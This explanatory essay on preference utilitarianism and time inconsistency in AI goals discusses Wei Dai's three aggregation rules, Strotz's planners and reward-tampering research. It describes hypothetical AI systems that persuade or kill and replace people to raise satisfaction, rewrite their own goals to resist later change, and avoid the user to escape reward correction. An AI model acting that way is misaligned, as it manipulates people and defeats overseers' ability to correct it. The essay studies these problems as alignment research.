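# Preference utilitarianism and time inconsistency: AI systems that satisfy current preferences, change them, and cannot keep past commitments

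## The question: which preferences should an AI satisfy, and from what time?

Preference utilitarianism, in the standard wording given by Zinke in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, holds that an action is morally good if and only if it maximizes overall preference satisfaction, summed over everyone who counts. This definition doesn't specify a time, which matters because people change their minds, die, and have children who want other things. A preference utilitarian therefore has to decide whether to count the preferences people have now, the ones they used to have, or the ones they will come to have.

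The omission is mostly harmless when a person tries to live by the theory, because one person has little effect on what everyone else wants. It matters much more for an AI. A sufficiently powerful one could change what people want, or determine who will be alive to want anything, and this would change the standard by which its own success is measured.

The puzzle also arises for AI designers who do not call themselves utilitarians. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values) treats those values as preferences, sometimes openly and sometimes under the names "reward" or "utility".

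### Preferences, numbers and feelings

In this literature, a preference is only a ranking of world-histories, which are complete courses of events, past and future. For example, a woman who wants the forest near her town to outlive her ranks histories in which it still stands in 2200 above histories in which it doesn't, although she won't live to see either.

A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers, with higher numbers for the histories the person prefers more. Suppose Ana gives 10 to a history in which the forest stands and 2 to one in which the town fells it for housing, while Ben gives them 4 and 7. A preference utilitarian adds the numbers, gets 14 for the forest and 9 for the houses, and keeps the forest. When the outcome is uncertain, the preference utilitarian maximizes expected utility, the average of the possible numbers weighted by their probabilities.

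Maximizing expected utility only means choosing well given some utility function, and a perfectly selfish agent can do it. Utilitarianism adds the claim that everyone's utilities go into one total. It also assumes that Ana's 10 and Ben's 7 are measured on a common scale. That is a large assumption, and no simple measurement can establish it. We can grant it for now, because the problem with time would arise even with a common scale.

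A preference is satisfied when what the person wants actually happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Suppose a man goes on holiday and asks his neighbour to water his tomatoes. The neighbour forgets and the tomatoes die, but he texts the man that they look splendid. The man feels satisfied, even though his preference that the tomatoes live has not been. If the neighbour had kept the tomatoes alive but never texted, the man's preference would have been satisfied while he worried about them.

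Pleasure and preference satisfaction usually go together. *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, a first-person essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, puts the overlap at maybe 90% for its writer's own selfish preferences. Its exceptions include a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling and people who would refuse to enter a machine that gives them blissful experiences.

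The distinction between happiness and preferences matters because an AI could change either one. In the comments on the LessWrong post *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, John Maxwell wrote that he wouldn't much mind if an AI persuaded him to be happier with the world as it is, since his life was already unimaginably good next to a medieval peasant's. Nick Tarleton replied that this conflated two things that are distinct in principle. He thought he would accept an upgrade to his happiness, but he did not want his "real" preferences to change, though he admitted he was using "real" loosely. He also conceded that "satisfied" sounds more like a word for an emotion, which is probably why the two are easy to confuse.

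Philosophers worried about changing preferences before anyone connected the problem to AI. Preference utilitarians have long argued over whether to exclude some preferences because of their content, such as antisocial or irrational ones. Time raises a separate difficulty, because a person may no longer hold a preference that was decent and rational. Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, asked whether a theory that equates a person's welfare with satisfied preferences can cope with such change. He thought two facts together weaken the case for such a theory: people care about which preferences they have, and they can change their minds about which preferences it is good for them to have.

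### From Felicifia to LessWrong

In May 2007, a user called DanielLC posted a question on Felicifia, a small web forum for utilitarians: if the point of preference utilitarianism is for the world to match what people want, wouldn't it "be much easier to change peoples’ preferences than the universe?" The original site disappeared around 2007, but someone later found an archived copy during a LessWrong discussion titled *Felicifia*.

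DanielLC noticed that a preference is satisfied when what a person wants matches how the world is, and that changing either one can produce the match. Zinke describes the same two strategies. Standard preference utilitarianism concentrates on changing the world to fit people's preferences, but changing the preferences produces a match just as well, and this seems morally right to Zinke in some cases.

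Wei Dai took up DanielLC's question in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, posted on LessWrong on 15 January 2010. He is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, and Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* also credits him with long-standing contributions to AI safety and decision theory. He extended the question by supposing that somebody programs a superintelligent AI to be a preference utilitarian. The programmer then has to specify exactly whose utilities go into the sum, and Wei Dai considered three ways of doing so.

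### Three rules for whose preferences count

Call the first one the whole-history rule:

$$U(w) = \sum_{i \in P(w)} u_i(w)$$

Here $w$ is a world-history, $P(w)$ is the set of people (meaning any morally relevant agents) who exist at any time in it, and $u_i(w)$ is the number person $i$ gives $w$. This goal is flawed because an AI pursuing it might kill everyone now alive and create new people who are easier to please, or use its intelligence to persuade the living to be content with things as they are.

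The formula has a single $u_i$ for each person, and Wei Dai doesn't say how to score a person whose preferences change. His worry about persuasion only makes sense if that person's later preferences count, because an AI that had to score the world by her original preferences would gain nothing by persuading her to change them.

The second is the current-preference rule, which counts the people who exist when the AI makes its decision, by the preferences they have then:

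$$U'_t(w) = \sum_{i \in P_t} u_{i,t}(w)$$

$P_t$ is the set of people alive at the moment of decision $t$, and $u_{i,t}$ is person $i$'s utility function at that moment. Wei Dai writes U′ without the subscript, which is included here because the rule is a different function at every moment. This creates time inconsistency, because the AI may later reject a plan it had judged best without having learned any new facts. Time inconsistency belongs to a wider family of problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes as cases in which each choice in a series seems well suited to one's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

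The fixed-date rule holds the date still:

$$U''(w) = \sum_{i \in P_{T_0}} u_{i,T_0}(w)$$

The AI permanently counts only the people who existed on one chosen date, $T_0$, and the preferences they had then. Wei Dai thought an AI that follows U′ would adopt this goal if it could rewrite its own, but he did not propose it. The goal is consistent, but it lets whoever was alive on an arbitrary date shape the whole future of the universe.

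Three hypothetical people help illustrate the differences. Rosa is alive in 2030 and dies in 2055. Ines is alive in both 2030 and 2070, but changes her mind about most things in 2045. Teo is born in 2050 and is still alive in 2070. An AI must make decisions in 2030 and 2070.

| Rule | Who counts in the 2030 decision | Who counts in the 2070 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-history rule (U) | Rosa, Ines, and Teo if the history includes him | Rosa, Ines and Teo |
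| Current-preference rule (U′) | Rosa, and Ines as she is in 2030 | Ines as she is in 2070, and Teo |
| Fixed-date rule (U″), with 2030 as the date | Rosa, and Ines as she is in 2030 | Rosa, and Ines as she was in 2030 |

Teo's "if" in the first row creates a problem for U because in 2030 the AI can still affect whether he exists, and therefore whose preferences it has to satisfy. Ines's case matters as much as the births and deaths do. One commenter, LauraABJ, thought changes within a single life were a far worse problem than differences between generations, and gave the example of a heroin addict, who really does prefer heroin to a normal life while addicted.

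### Wei Dai's own view, and what he said later

Wei Dai, who wrote the post, said he was not a utilitarian but had some intellectual sympathy for the view, and wanted to see its most coherent positions and hear its strongest arguments. He was replying to a commenter, wedrifid, who had said that the fixed-date outcome was the right one and that he found utilitarianism as people usually describe it naive, "verging on silly". Accordingly, the post ends by asking for solutions. It mentions one candidate, the economist Robin Hanson's approach, which tries to take in the preferences of past, future and merely possible people. Wei Dai thought Hanson had not worked it out in detail.

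He does not seem to have found an answer that satisfied him. A later comment, evidently also his, *Want to try answering my questions/problems about preference utilitarianism?*, raises a problem unrelated to time, that a preference utilitarian might count some preferences twice. On some theories of rational choice, an agent already has reason to give weight to another agent's preferences when their decisions are linked, so that if one does this, the other tends to do the same. A preference utilitarian would also care about those preferences for their own sake. The comment describes its writer's position as "one of high confusion and uncertainty".

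Wei Dai (2025) returned to the time inconsistency problem fifteen years later in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, posted on 9 November, which lists the AI risk problems he had tried over his career to make "legible", meaning easy for other people to see and understand. Utilitarianism appears under problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas, with two links and no discussion. One of the links is almost certainly to the 2010 post, since LessWrong records that the newer post mentions it. Wei Dai does not say whether anybody has solved the problem, but he offers the whole list as a partial guide to what may still need explaining to AI researchers, company leaders and policymakers, among others, so he evidently still considered it open.

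A reader asked whether anyone outside the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, had made progress on any of the listed problems. Wei Dai answered that not a lot came to mind. His two examples were work on decision theory and some attempted fixes to a particular alignment scheme, neither of them about utilitarianism. This is one man's recollection of a long and mixed list. He also said that his main aim was to make it less likely that people build or deploy very powerful AI without knowing that such problems exist, rather than to make progress on them.

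Another commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* doubted that the esoteric entries deserve much effort. This commenter argued that the longer a problem has been around without a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, the more likely it is that it never will, at least if the AI is already "aligned in the ordinary sense". That seems a fair challenge to some of the list, but it is weaker here because the 2010 post does describe a catastrophe, in which the AI kills everybody and starts again with people who are easier to satisfy. One can object that no aligned AI would do this, but if "aligned" means aligned with people's preferences, somebody still has to specify whose preferences and from what time.

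Comments from 2010 already raised most of the questions to investigate next. One is whether an AI can satisfy people's preferences without changing them. The researcher Stuart Armstrong thought a simple fix might be to have the AI ignore its effect on preferences and to give it a large penalty for deaths. A commenter called arbimote then asked about a person whom the AI freezes to save his life. While frozen, he seems to have no current preferences, so it isn't obvious that an AI that counts only current preferences has any reason to thaw him. He may also have agreed to be frozen only because the AI promised to wake him, which raises the question of whether an AI can keep its promises if its goal changes whenever the people around it change.

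## Satisfying a preference or replacing it with an easier one

DanielLC's question on Felicifia becomes a definite argument once an AI follows the whole-history rule, U. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI picks the action with the highest expected total.
2. A person's number can go up because the world comes closer to what she wants, or because what she wants comes closer to the world. The total rises by the same amount either way.
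3. The AI can influence what people want and who exists.
4. Sometimes this raises the total by more than anything the AI could do for the existing people as they are.

So the AI will sometimes persuade or replace people instead of helping them. The first premise just states what it means to give an AI this goal. The second follows from how the sum works, if people's later preferences count. The other two depend on how capable the AI is, and are easy to believe of a superintelligence. If a woman wants to live on Mars, for example, the AI can build her a colony there or talk her out of it in an afternoon.

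Suppose ten people each give 4 points to the history in which the AI leaves everything alone. The top of the scale is 10, for a person who gets everything she wants, and there is no bottom. The AI has four options:

| What the AI does | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 people at 4 | 40 |
| Improves the world | 10 people at 6 | 60 |
| Persuades people to like the world as it is | 10 people at 9 | 90 |
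| Kills everyone and creates twenty easily pleased people | 10 people at 0, 20 people at 10 | 200 |

The AI therefore kills everyone. The numbers are hypothetical, and different ones could make improving the world the best option. The example only shows that U itself does not rule out the other two.

### What the dead contribute to the sum

The ten people still count in the sum after they are killed, because they existed at some time in the history. The example assumes they rate that history 0, but most people would probably give a far lower number to a history in which an AI murders them. Replacement beats persuasion only if their average rating is above −11, because at −11 the total is 90, the same as under persuasion.

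This gives less protection than it seems to, because the AI also decides how many people to create. If it can keep creating people, it can outweigh any finite loss. For example, if each of the ten victims contributes −100, they contribute −1,000 together, but 110 new people at 10 points each bring the total back up to 100.

An AI could also combine the two strategies. Zinke imagines a starving man, Ben. We could feed him or try to persuade him to want the eternal tranquility of death. If an AI persuades the ten to welcome their replacement, and they come to rate it at 9, the total is 290.

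### Which of a person's two utility functions counts

Persuasion gets 90 points if we count people's later preferences, but the formula for U doesn't specify whether to count them. If we use their original preferences instead, persuasion gets 4 points per person, or 40 in total, because it changes people's opinions and leaves the rest of the world as it was.

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*, discusses several views of self-interest that could fill this gap. On one view, described by the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, a person's future good is whatever he would want now if he could foresee all the consequences. This gives persuasion 4 points. On another view, what is good for people is getting what they want while they still want it, which gives 9.

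A third kind of view counts preferences from every period of a person's life. If we weight them by how long the person holds them, persuasion averages 6.5 points for someone with half her life ahead of her, compared with 6 for improving the world. Persuasion scores higher for anyone who has more than two-fifths of life left, so an AI that followed this version would have a reason to persuade people while they are young.

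### The forest, or getting what we want

Philosophers had already noticed an ambiguity in preference utilitarianism that helps explain why persuasion earns any points. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) distinguished two views of what a preference utilitarian considers valuable in itself. Österberg defends the satisfaction interpretation, on which the value lies in our getting what we want. Rabinowicz defends the object interpretation, on which the value lies in the thing we want.

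Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a short Swedish version of his side of the argument, illustrates this with people who want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. One view is that it is good that these people get their wish, and the other is that it is good that the forest survives. The two are hard to tell apart as long as people want the forest to survive, since they get their wish exactly when it does. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, points out that the two views need not disagree about how well off anybody is.

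The two interpretations differ about a case in which nobody cares about the forest. Its survival would then be worth nothing on the satisfaction interpretation, but it would still be good on the object interpretation, because its value depends on our actual preferences, and we may want the forest to survive even in the case where we don't care about it. Rabinowicz calls such preferences categorical. His example is wanting to understand the theory of relativity, as opposed to wanting to understand it only if one still wants to. Not every preference is categorical. A man who plans to have ice cream tomorrow presumably wants it only if he still feels like it then.

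The object interpretation seems like the right way to stop an AI from persuading us to forget the forest instead of protecting it. By the preferences we have now, the forest is worth as much after the persuasion as before, so the AI gains nothing by persuading us. The interpretation also fits how people think about what they want. Van Weelden's example is Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner. She cares about the meeting, and may be indifferent to the more complicated state of affairs in which she both wants to meet him and does. An AI that replaced her wish with one for something she already has would satisfy a desire without giving her anything she had cared about.

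Applying the object interpretation to an AI requires a further assumption, though. Rabinowicz wrote about preferences people might have had, whereas the AI's victims really will have new ones. He admits that it is hard to justify favouring actual preferences over hypothetical ones, and his best answer is to ask why he should care about perspectives that aren't real. That doesn't help here, because once the AI has persuaded everyone, only the new preferences are real. To rule out persuasion, we have to add that the preferences people hold when the AI decides take priority over the ones they will hold afterwards.

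It is also unclear whether the object interpretation is still utilitarian. Van Roojen (1996) thinks its defenders are motivated by trust in people as judges of what is valuable, while defenders of the satisfaction interpretation are motivated by concern for people's welfare. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) make a similar objection and add that, on the object interpretation, a world without any preferences could be valuable. The question matters in practice because, if the people of 2070 have all come to prefer farmland, by whatever route, an AI that still follows the preferences of 2030 will keep the forest against the wishes of everyone alive.

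### Crediting only changes to the world

A more direct remedy is to give the AI no credit for changing preferences. Zinke calls this radical world-directed utilitarianism, on which an action is good if and only if it maximizes the satisfaction of the preferences people actually have. In the worked example, the score for persuasion drops to 40 and the score for replacement to 0, since the twenty newcomers have no preferences when the AI chooses. The AI therefore improves the world instead of persuading or replacing people.

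Zinke thinks the view is wrong, because sometimes we should change what people want. In her first case, a teenager named Ann longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Singing lessons won't help, so it seems right for her parents to interest her in painting or sports, or perhaps introduce her to punk music. Ann later wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, while her fiancé wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and are set on going together, so they can't both get what they want unless one of them changes their preference.

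A defender of the world-directed view could answer that Ann has other preferences too. She presumably wants to be good at something and to have other people enjoy what she does, and her parents serve those existing wishes when they buy her paints. This seems right, but it makes the view much more permissive, because an AI could defend a great deal of persuasion by pointing to some vaguer wish the person already had.

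Zinke doesn't want to allow every change either. She imagines a preference adjustment machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and makes the person want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person wants it to be even. Plugging everyone in would maximize satisfaction, but Zinke, like many others, finds it counterintuitive that we should do so.

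She therefore considers a compromise, which is to satisfy people's actual preferences first and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. She doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify this, because the obvious reasons for it concern autonomy, and preference utilitarians count only satisfaction as good. The compromise would also restrain an AI very little. The honeymoon problem is a common one, and among billions of people almost every preference conflicts with somebody else's, so an AI allowed to change preferences whenever it can't satisfy them all would be allowed to change almost any of them.

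### Preferences created in order to satisfy them

Derek Parfit, whom Zinke quotes, described a man who offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he would always supply it. You would satisfy a powerful preference every day, but it is hard to see how your life would be better.

Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, a doctrine he calls antifrustrationism. So creating a preference and then satisfying it achieves nothing, while creating one and failing to satisfy it does harm. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post that criticizes the philosopher Johann Frick's broader view, reports his similar observation that we have no reason to make extra promises just to keep them.

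In the worked example, we now count only frustration, which is how far each person falls short of 10. Doing nothing leaves 60 points of frustration and improving the world leaves 40. Replacement, previously the best option, is now the worst. It leaves 100 points, all from the ten dead, and the satisfaction of the twenty newcomers does not offset them.

Persuasion, however, leaves only 10 points of frustration, and is now the best option. Fehige's doctrine gives no credit for creating satisfied preferences, but an AI that persuades people also removes frustrated ones, which the doctrine counts as an improvement. To deny that this is an improvement, one would have to say that a preference can remain frustrated after its owner has given it up. The doctrine also has the uncomfortable implication that no world full of happy people could be better than an empty one, because a world with no preferences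 contains no frustration.

The reversal also shows that the original example's case for replacement has a weakness, because it depends on where zero utility is set. Counting frustration amounts to subtracting 10 from everybody's utility. This makes no difference to the choice between improving the world and persuading people, since the same ten people exist either way, but it makes a large difference when one option adds twenty people. A ranking of histories doesn't determine the zero point, so whoever programs an AI to follow U has to choose it.

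### Is it so bad to learn to be content?

Some readers of Wei Dai's post did not mind the idea of an AI that persuades people to change their preferences. The cryptographer Hal Finney wrote that he wouldn't be so quick to discard it, because there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade people, so the result would not be a disaster. He also pointed to the long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as one finds it. Another commenter, denisbider, said that Buddhism recommends exactly this.

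Wei Dai replied that if persuasion has limits, the AI would modify people physically instead. He also described an AI that finds itself too stupid to persuade us and builds a cleverer one to advise it. The second AI alters the first so that it is perfectly satisfied with things as they are. Both then shut down, "mission accomplished", leaving humanity unchanged. This answers Finney's first point well, because it means that weak persuasion does not make the rule safe or even useful. It does not weaken his second point, because people who take advice about contentment often are better off.

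Heathwood gives the most careful defence of changing one's desires, in reply to the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Dorsey imagines an Air Force pilot called Faith who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the last tests or swallow a pill that would make her permanently prefer being a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. He argues that a future preference cannot count in favour of an action if the person would have that preference only because of the action. This principle would also stop an AI from counting the preferences it creates by persuasion as a reason to persuade people.

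Heathwood suspects that our dislike of mind-altering pills, the length of time Faith has had her dream, and the greater prestige of astronauts all distort our judgment. So he replaces Faith with Riesen, who has to paint his house white or gray. Riesen prefers white but would prefer gray if he thought a little longer, and he will be glad of whichever color he picks. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that Riesen should choose white now and that thinking longer would be a mistake. Heathwood finds this implausible, and concludes that from the standpoint of self-interest it is just as reasonable to change your desires to fit the world as to change the world to fit your desires.

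He seems to be right about Riesen. But Riesen changes his mind through his own thinking, about something that hardly matters to him, and nobody is steering him. The situation differs in all these respects when an AI chooses its arguments because they will make people easier to please. Heathwood's case does show that a blanket ban on counting preferences that result from an action would be too strict, because it would also count against letting people think.

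How the change comes about may matter more. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has what Elster calls an adaptive preference, because he stops wanting the grapes when he can't have them and doesn't notice that this is why. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can get, which is closer to what Finney had in mind. U scores both the same. It even gives an AI a reason to exploit adaptive preferences, since people who lose an option may stop wanting it without being persuaded.

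A commenter called mattnewport noticed many more books about resisting short-term temptation, such as diet and personal finance books, than about being satisfied with being fat or poor. He took this to suggest that people who can shape their own preferences generally want changes that serve their long-term interests. Bookshops are weak evidence, and there are plenty of books on acceptance too. But he made a useful distinction between people changing their own preferences, which didn't really worry him, and an AI changing them to make them easier to satisfy, which he found "rather disturbing".

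### How strong an objection to being changed would have to be

Kutta, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, thought this reluctance solved the problem. He argued that if people prefer not to have their preferences adjusted, an AI cannot adjust them to match the universe, or can do so only to the extent that people currently want to be changed. This is too strong as a claim about what is possible, because an AI might violate that one preference in order to satisfy many others. The question is then how heavily the violation counts against the preferences it helps satisfy.

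Suppose each of the ten people takes $c$ points off any history in which the AI persuades them. If the later preferences count and people still object after being persuaded, the persuaded history is worth $9 - c$ per person, against 6 for improving the world. The objection blocks the change only if $c$ is greater than 3, which is a lot for people who started at 4. If $c$ is 2, persuasion still has the higher total, 70 to 60.

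However, Zinke considers the same defence and replies that whoever changes a preference should first change the person's preference against having it changed. In the worked example, the AI would first persuade people that there is nothing wrong with persuasion, which brings $c$ down to zero and the total back to 90. She notes one possible exception, a preference that nobody interfere with that preference itself. Nobody can remove it without violating it, but the other gains might still outweigh the violation, so it would again block the change only if a person held it at more than 3 points.

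If the original preferences count instead, persuasion is worth $4 - c$ and loses to improvement even when $c$ is zero. The objection is then unnecessary. It makes a difference mainly if both sets of preferences count. Take the version that weights preferences by how long a person holds them, and let $s$ be the share of her life that comes after the persuasion. If she drops her objection along with her old preferences, improving the world wins when

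$$(1-s)(4-c) + 9s < 6, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{5s-2}{1-s}.$$

Someone with half her life ahead needs an objection worth more than 1 point, and someone with four-fifths ahead needs one worth more than 10, so the young, who would live with the change longest, would have to object most strongly. These objections don't help against replacement, in which the AI doesn't adjust anybody's preferences. The ten people can block replacement only if each rates it below −14 and the AI can't create more people.

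Kutta's defence works best if the AI has to consult the preferences people have before it does anything to them, which seems to be what he intended. He held that people already care deeply about their future selves, future generations and animals, so anything worth considering is already among their current preferences. Adding anything else, he wrote, would be as arbitrary as picking a random AI that wants only paperclips and maximizing its utility function.

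## Why counting only current preferences makes an AI inconsistent over time

The current-preference rule, U′, gives an AI no credit for replacing people or persuading them to be content. But the AI makes more than one decision, and people's preferences may change between decisions. The AI may then undo what it has just done.

### What counts as time inconsistency

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who plans his spending for years ahead and is free to reconsider later. Strotz concluded that this person generally won't keep to the plan, even if everything turns out as he expected, including his own future desires. A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner drops it even though nothing has surprised him.

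The condition matters because many changes of plan are harmless. Suppose an AI decides to build a library and then learns that the site floods every spring. It should change its plan, but its goal stays the same, because it always ranked histories with a flooded library low and has only now learned that its plan leads to one. Under U′, the ranking itself changes, so even an AI that knew in 2030 exactly what everybody would want in 2070 would reject in 2070 some of the plans it had judged best in 2030.

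Caring less about the distant future doesn't make a planner inconsistent either. At date $\tau$, Strotz's planner maximizes

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction he gets at time $t$ from consuming $C(t)$, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far away $t$ is. Strotz showed that the planner keeps to his plan exactly when this weight changes at a constant rate, so that $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$. As the present moves forward, every weight then changes by the same factor, and the ranking of plans stays as it was.

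Suppose a person can have 10 units of enjoyment next year or 15 the year after. If each year of delay halves the weight he gives to enjoyment, the two options are worth 5 and 3.75 today, and 10 and 7.5 a year from now, so he prefers the 10 both times. Now suppose the weights are 1 for the present, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after. Today the options are worth 5 and 6, so he plans to wait for the 15. A year later they are worth 10 and 7.5, so he takes the 10.

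U′ is inconsistent for a different reason. Both the set of people who count and their utility functions depend on the date, even though the AI applies no discount of its own. Strotz described a similar case, in which the oldest of several brothers divides an estate's yearly income among them. Everyone knows that each year the oldest will die and the next will take over. Each new head of the family may weigh the brothers differently and so overturn his predecessor's plan.

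### A library and a stadium

Suppose that Anna is the only person whose preferences count, and that an AI following U′ must build either a library or a stadium today. Today she values the library at 10 and the stadium at 2. Tomorrow she will value the library at 2 and the stadium at 10, and the AI can foresee this. Tomorrow the AI can also demolish the first building and put up the other, which would subtract 3 points by either day's values. On both days, she cares only about which building stands in the end and the points lost if the AI replaces one.

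A naive planner acts as though its goal will never change. It builds the library today. Tomorrow it compares 2 points for keeping the library with 10 − 3 = 7 points for replacing it with the stadium, so it demolishes the library. A foresighted planner predicts this and builds the stadium straight away. A bound planner builds the library and makes itself unable to demolish it later.

| Planner | What happens | Result by today's values | Result by tomorrow's values |
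|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Builds the library, then replaces it with the stadium | −1 | 7 |
| Foresighted | Builds the stadium | 2 | 10 |
| Bound | Builds the library and keeps it | 10 | 2 |

Strotz described the human versions of all three. He called the naive planner a spendthrift, and he called the other two strategies consistent planning and precommitment. He practised precommitment himself by taking his university salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he gave up some interest by doing so.

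The naive planner does worse than the foresighted one by both days' values, so Anna has no reason on either day to want an AI that plans this way. Choosing between the foresighted and the bound planner is much harder, because binding gains 8 points by today's values and loses 8 by tomorrow's, and we can't tell from the numbers which day's values to trust. An AI that judges by today's values would sacrifice up to 8 points to bind itself. If demolishing the library meant losing more than 8 points, the AI wouldn't need to bind itself, because tomorrow it would leave the library standing anyway.

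### Why the AI would rewrite its own goal

Wei Dai argued that an AI able to examine and modify its own program would use this ability to bind itself. The argument has four premises:

1. At some time $T_0$, the AI ranks its options by U′ as it stands at $T_0$.
2. If it leaves its program alone, its later decisions will follow U′ as it stands at those later times.
3. Some of those later decisions will be worse, by the $T_0$ ranking, than the decisions it would make if it kept that ranking.
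4. The AI can rewrite its program so that its later decisions do follow the $T_0$ ranking.

So the AI rewrites itself to follow the fixed-date rule, U″, unless the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. A naive planner would not do this, because it doesn't foresee that its goal will change. Wei Dai thought a reflective AI would notice the opportunity immediately. It would have little reason to wait, because any delay risks a change that is worse by its present values. The fixed date, which shapes the rest of history, would then be whenever the AI first had the chance to rewrite itself.

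The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a more general argument of this kind in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), claiming that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an AI that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goal to burning them, it would destroy what it now wants to preserve, so its present goal gives it a strong reason to keep the arsonist away.

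Omohundro also expected a self-improving AI to get rid of preferences that waste its resources. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. U′ can cause similar waste over time. If Anna's values swapped every day, the naive planner would demolish and rebuild every day, losing 30 points over ten swaps.

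Omohundro thought it hopeless for programmers to forbid an AI to alter its program, because a capable AI would treat the ban as another obstacle to its goal. Even an AI with a strong aversion to changing its own code might build another machine to run the changed code. In Anna's case, the AI could hand the library over to a second AI that follows U″.

He did allow that an AI might change its goal if the goal refers to the AI's own stored utility function, if storing the goal takes up too much space, or if a new goal would make a threat credible. For instance, an AI that adopted a taste for costly revenge might deter attackers. The first exception suggests a reply to Wei Dai, because Anna may have preferences about what the AI's goal should be. Suppose today she gives $g$ extra points to any history in which the AI keeps listening to her. Binding is still worth 10, but listening is now worth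 $2 + g$, so the AI leaves its goal open if $g$ is greater than 8.

One commenter on Wei Dai's post argued along these lines that the AI should fix its goal only if doing so best satisfied the people alive at the time. The commenter thought people's short-sightedness made this a concern, but expected that an AI that modelled us as smarter and closer to the people we want to be would be unlikely to commit to the preferences of a single date. That is possible, but 8 points is a lot for someone whose favourite building is worth 10.

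*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes Omohundro's conclusion more directly, by denying that rational agents tend to preserve their goals as a means of achieving them. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue anything it still wants. This seems a reasonable point about what rationality requires, but it has little force against Wei Dai's argument, because his AI rewrites itself since that option scores highest at $T_0$, not to avoid being irrational later.

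### What is the AI's "current utility function"?

Mitchell Porter, in a comment on Wei Dai's post, objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself this way. U′ depends on the time and U″ doesn't, so they can give the same future different scores. An AI whose goal really was U′ should therefore not replace it with U″. Porter thought the problem was that "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function depends on time.

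He is right about the ambiguity. On what we might call the snapshot reading, the AI scores complete futures only by the preferences people have at the moment of decision. Rewriting is then the best option at $T_0$, for the reasons Wei Dai gave. U′ will rank the options differently tomorrow, but that doesn't affect today's decision, because the AI uses only today's version of U′ to make it.

On the running-total reading, the AI's goal covers the whole series of moments. It scores each history by the preferences people have at every moment in it and adds up the results:

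$$V(w) = \sum_t U'_t(w)$$

This function doesn't change over time, so the AI has no reason to replace it, and Porter's objection succeeds. In Anna's case, keeping the library scores 10 + 2 = 12 and building the stadium scores 2 + 10 = 12, so the AI gains nothing by binding itself.

However, the AI could do better by preventing Anna from changing her mind. The library would then score 10 on both days, or 20 in total. The AI could also create easily pleased people, whose preferences would count toward the total as soon as they existed. The running total therefore restores consistency by bringing back the fault that U′ was meant to remove. Wei Dai's definition of U′ fits the snapshot reading, so his argument works against the rule he stated.

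### Agents that foresee a change of goal and agents that ignore it

The same two readings appear in research on reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI, usually called an agent, takes actions and receives numerical rewards. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward function, the program that calculates those rewards. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time. At time $k$, a standard agent maximizes

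$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

up to the final step $m$. It scores each future state by whatever settings are in force by then, so it may gain by changing them. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to score all future states by the present settings:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

This is called current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. If $\Theta$ stands for people's preferences, the standard agent resembles an AI that follows the running total, and the current-RF agent resembles one that follows U′.

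Current-RF agents are time-inconsistent, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of designing them. A TI-considering agent (TI is short for time inconsistency) predicts that its later actions will follow the later settings, and plans accordingly. Like the foresighted planner, it will bind itself if it can. A TI-ignoring agent, like Strotz's spendthrift, chooses each action as if all its later actions would follow the present settings, although they won't.

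The paper compares them in a small grid world, where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether a rock there earns +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The agent can flip either setting by stepping on a particular tile. Its designers want it to collect diamonds, but the initial settings mistakenly reward rocks. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects the settings. Everitt and colleagues worked out what an optimal agent of each type would do:

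| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Doesn't avoid the user, leaves the settings alone and collects diamonds |

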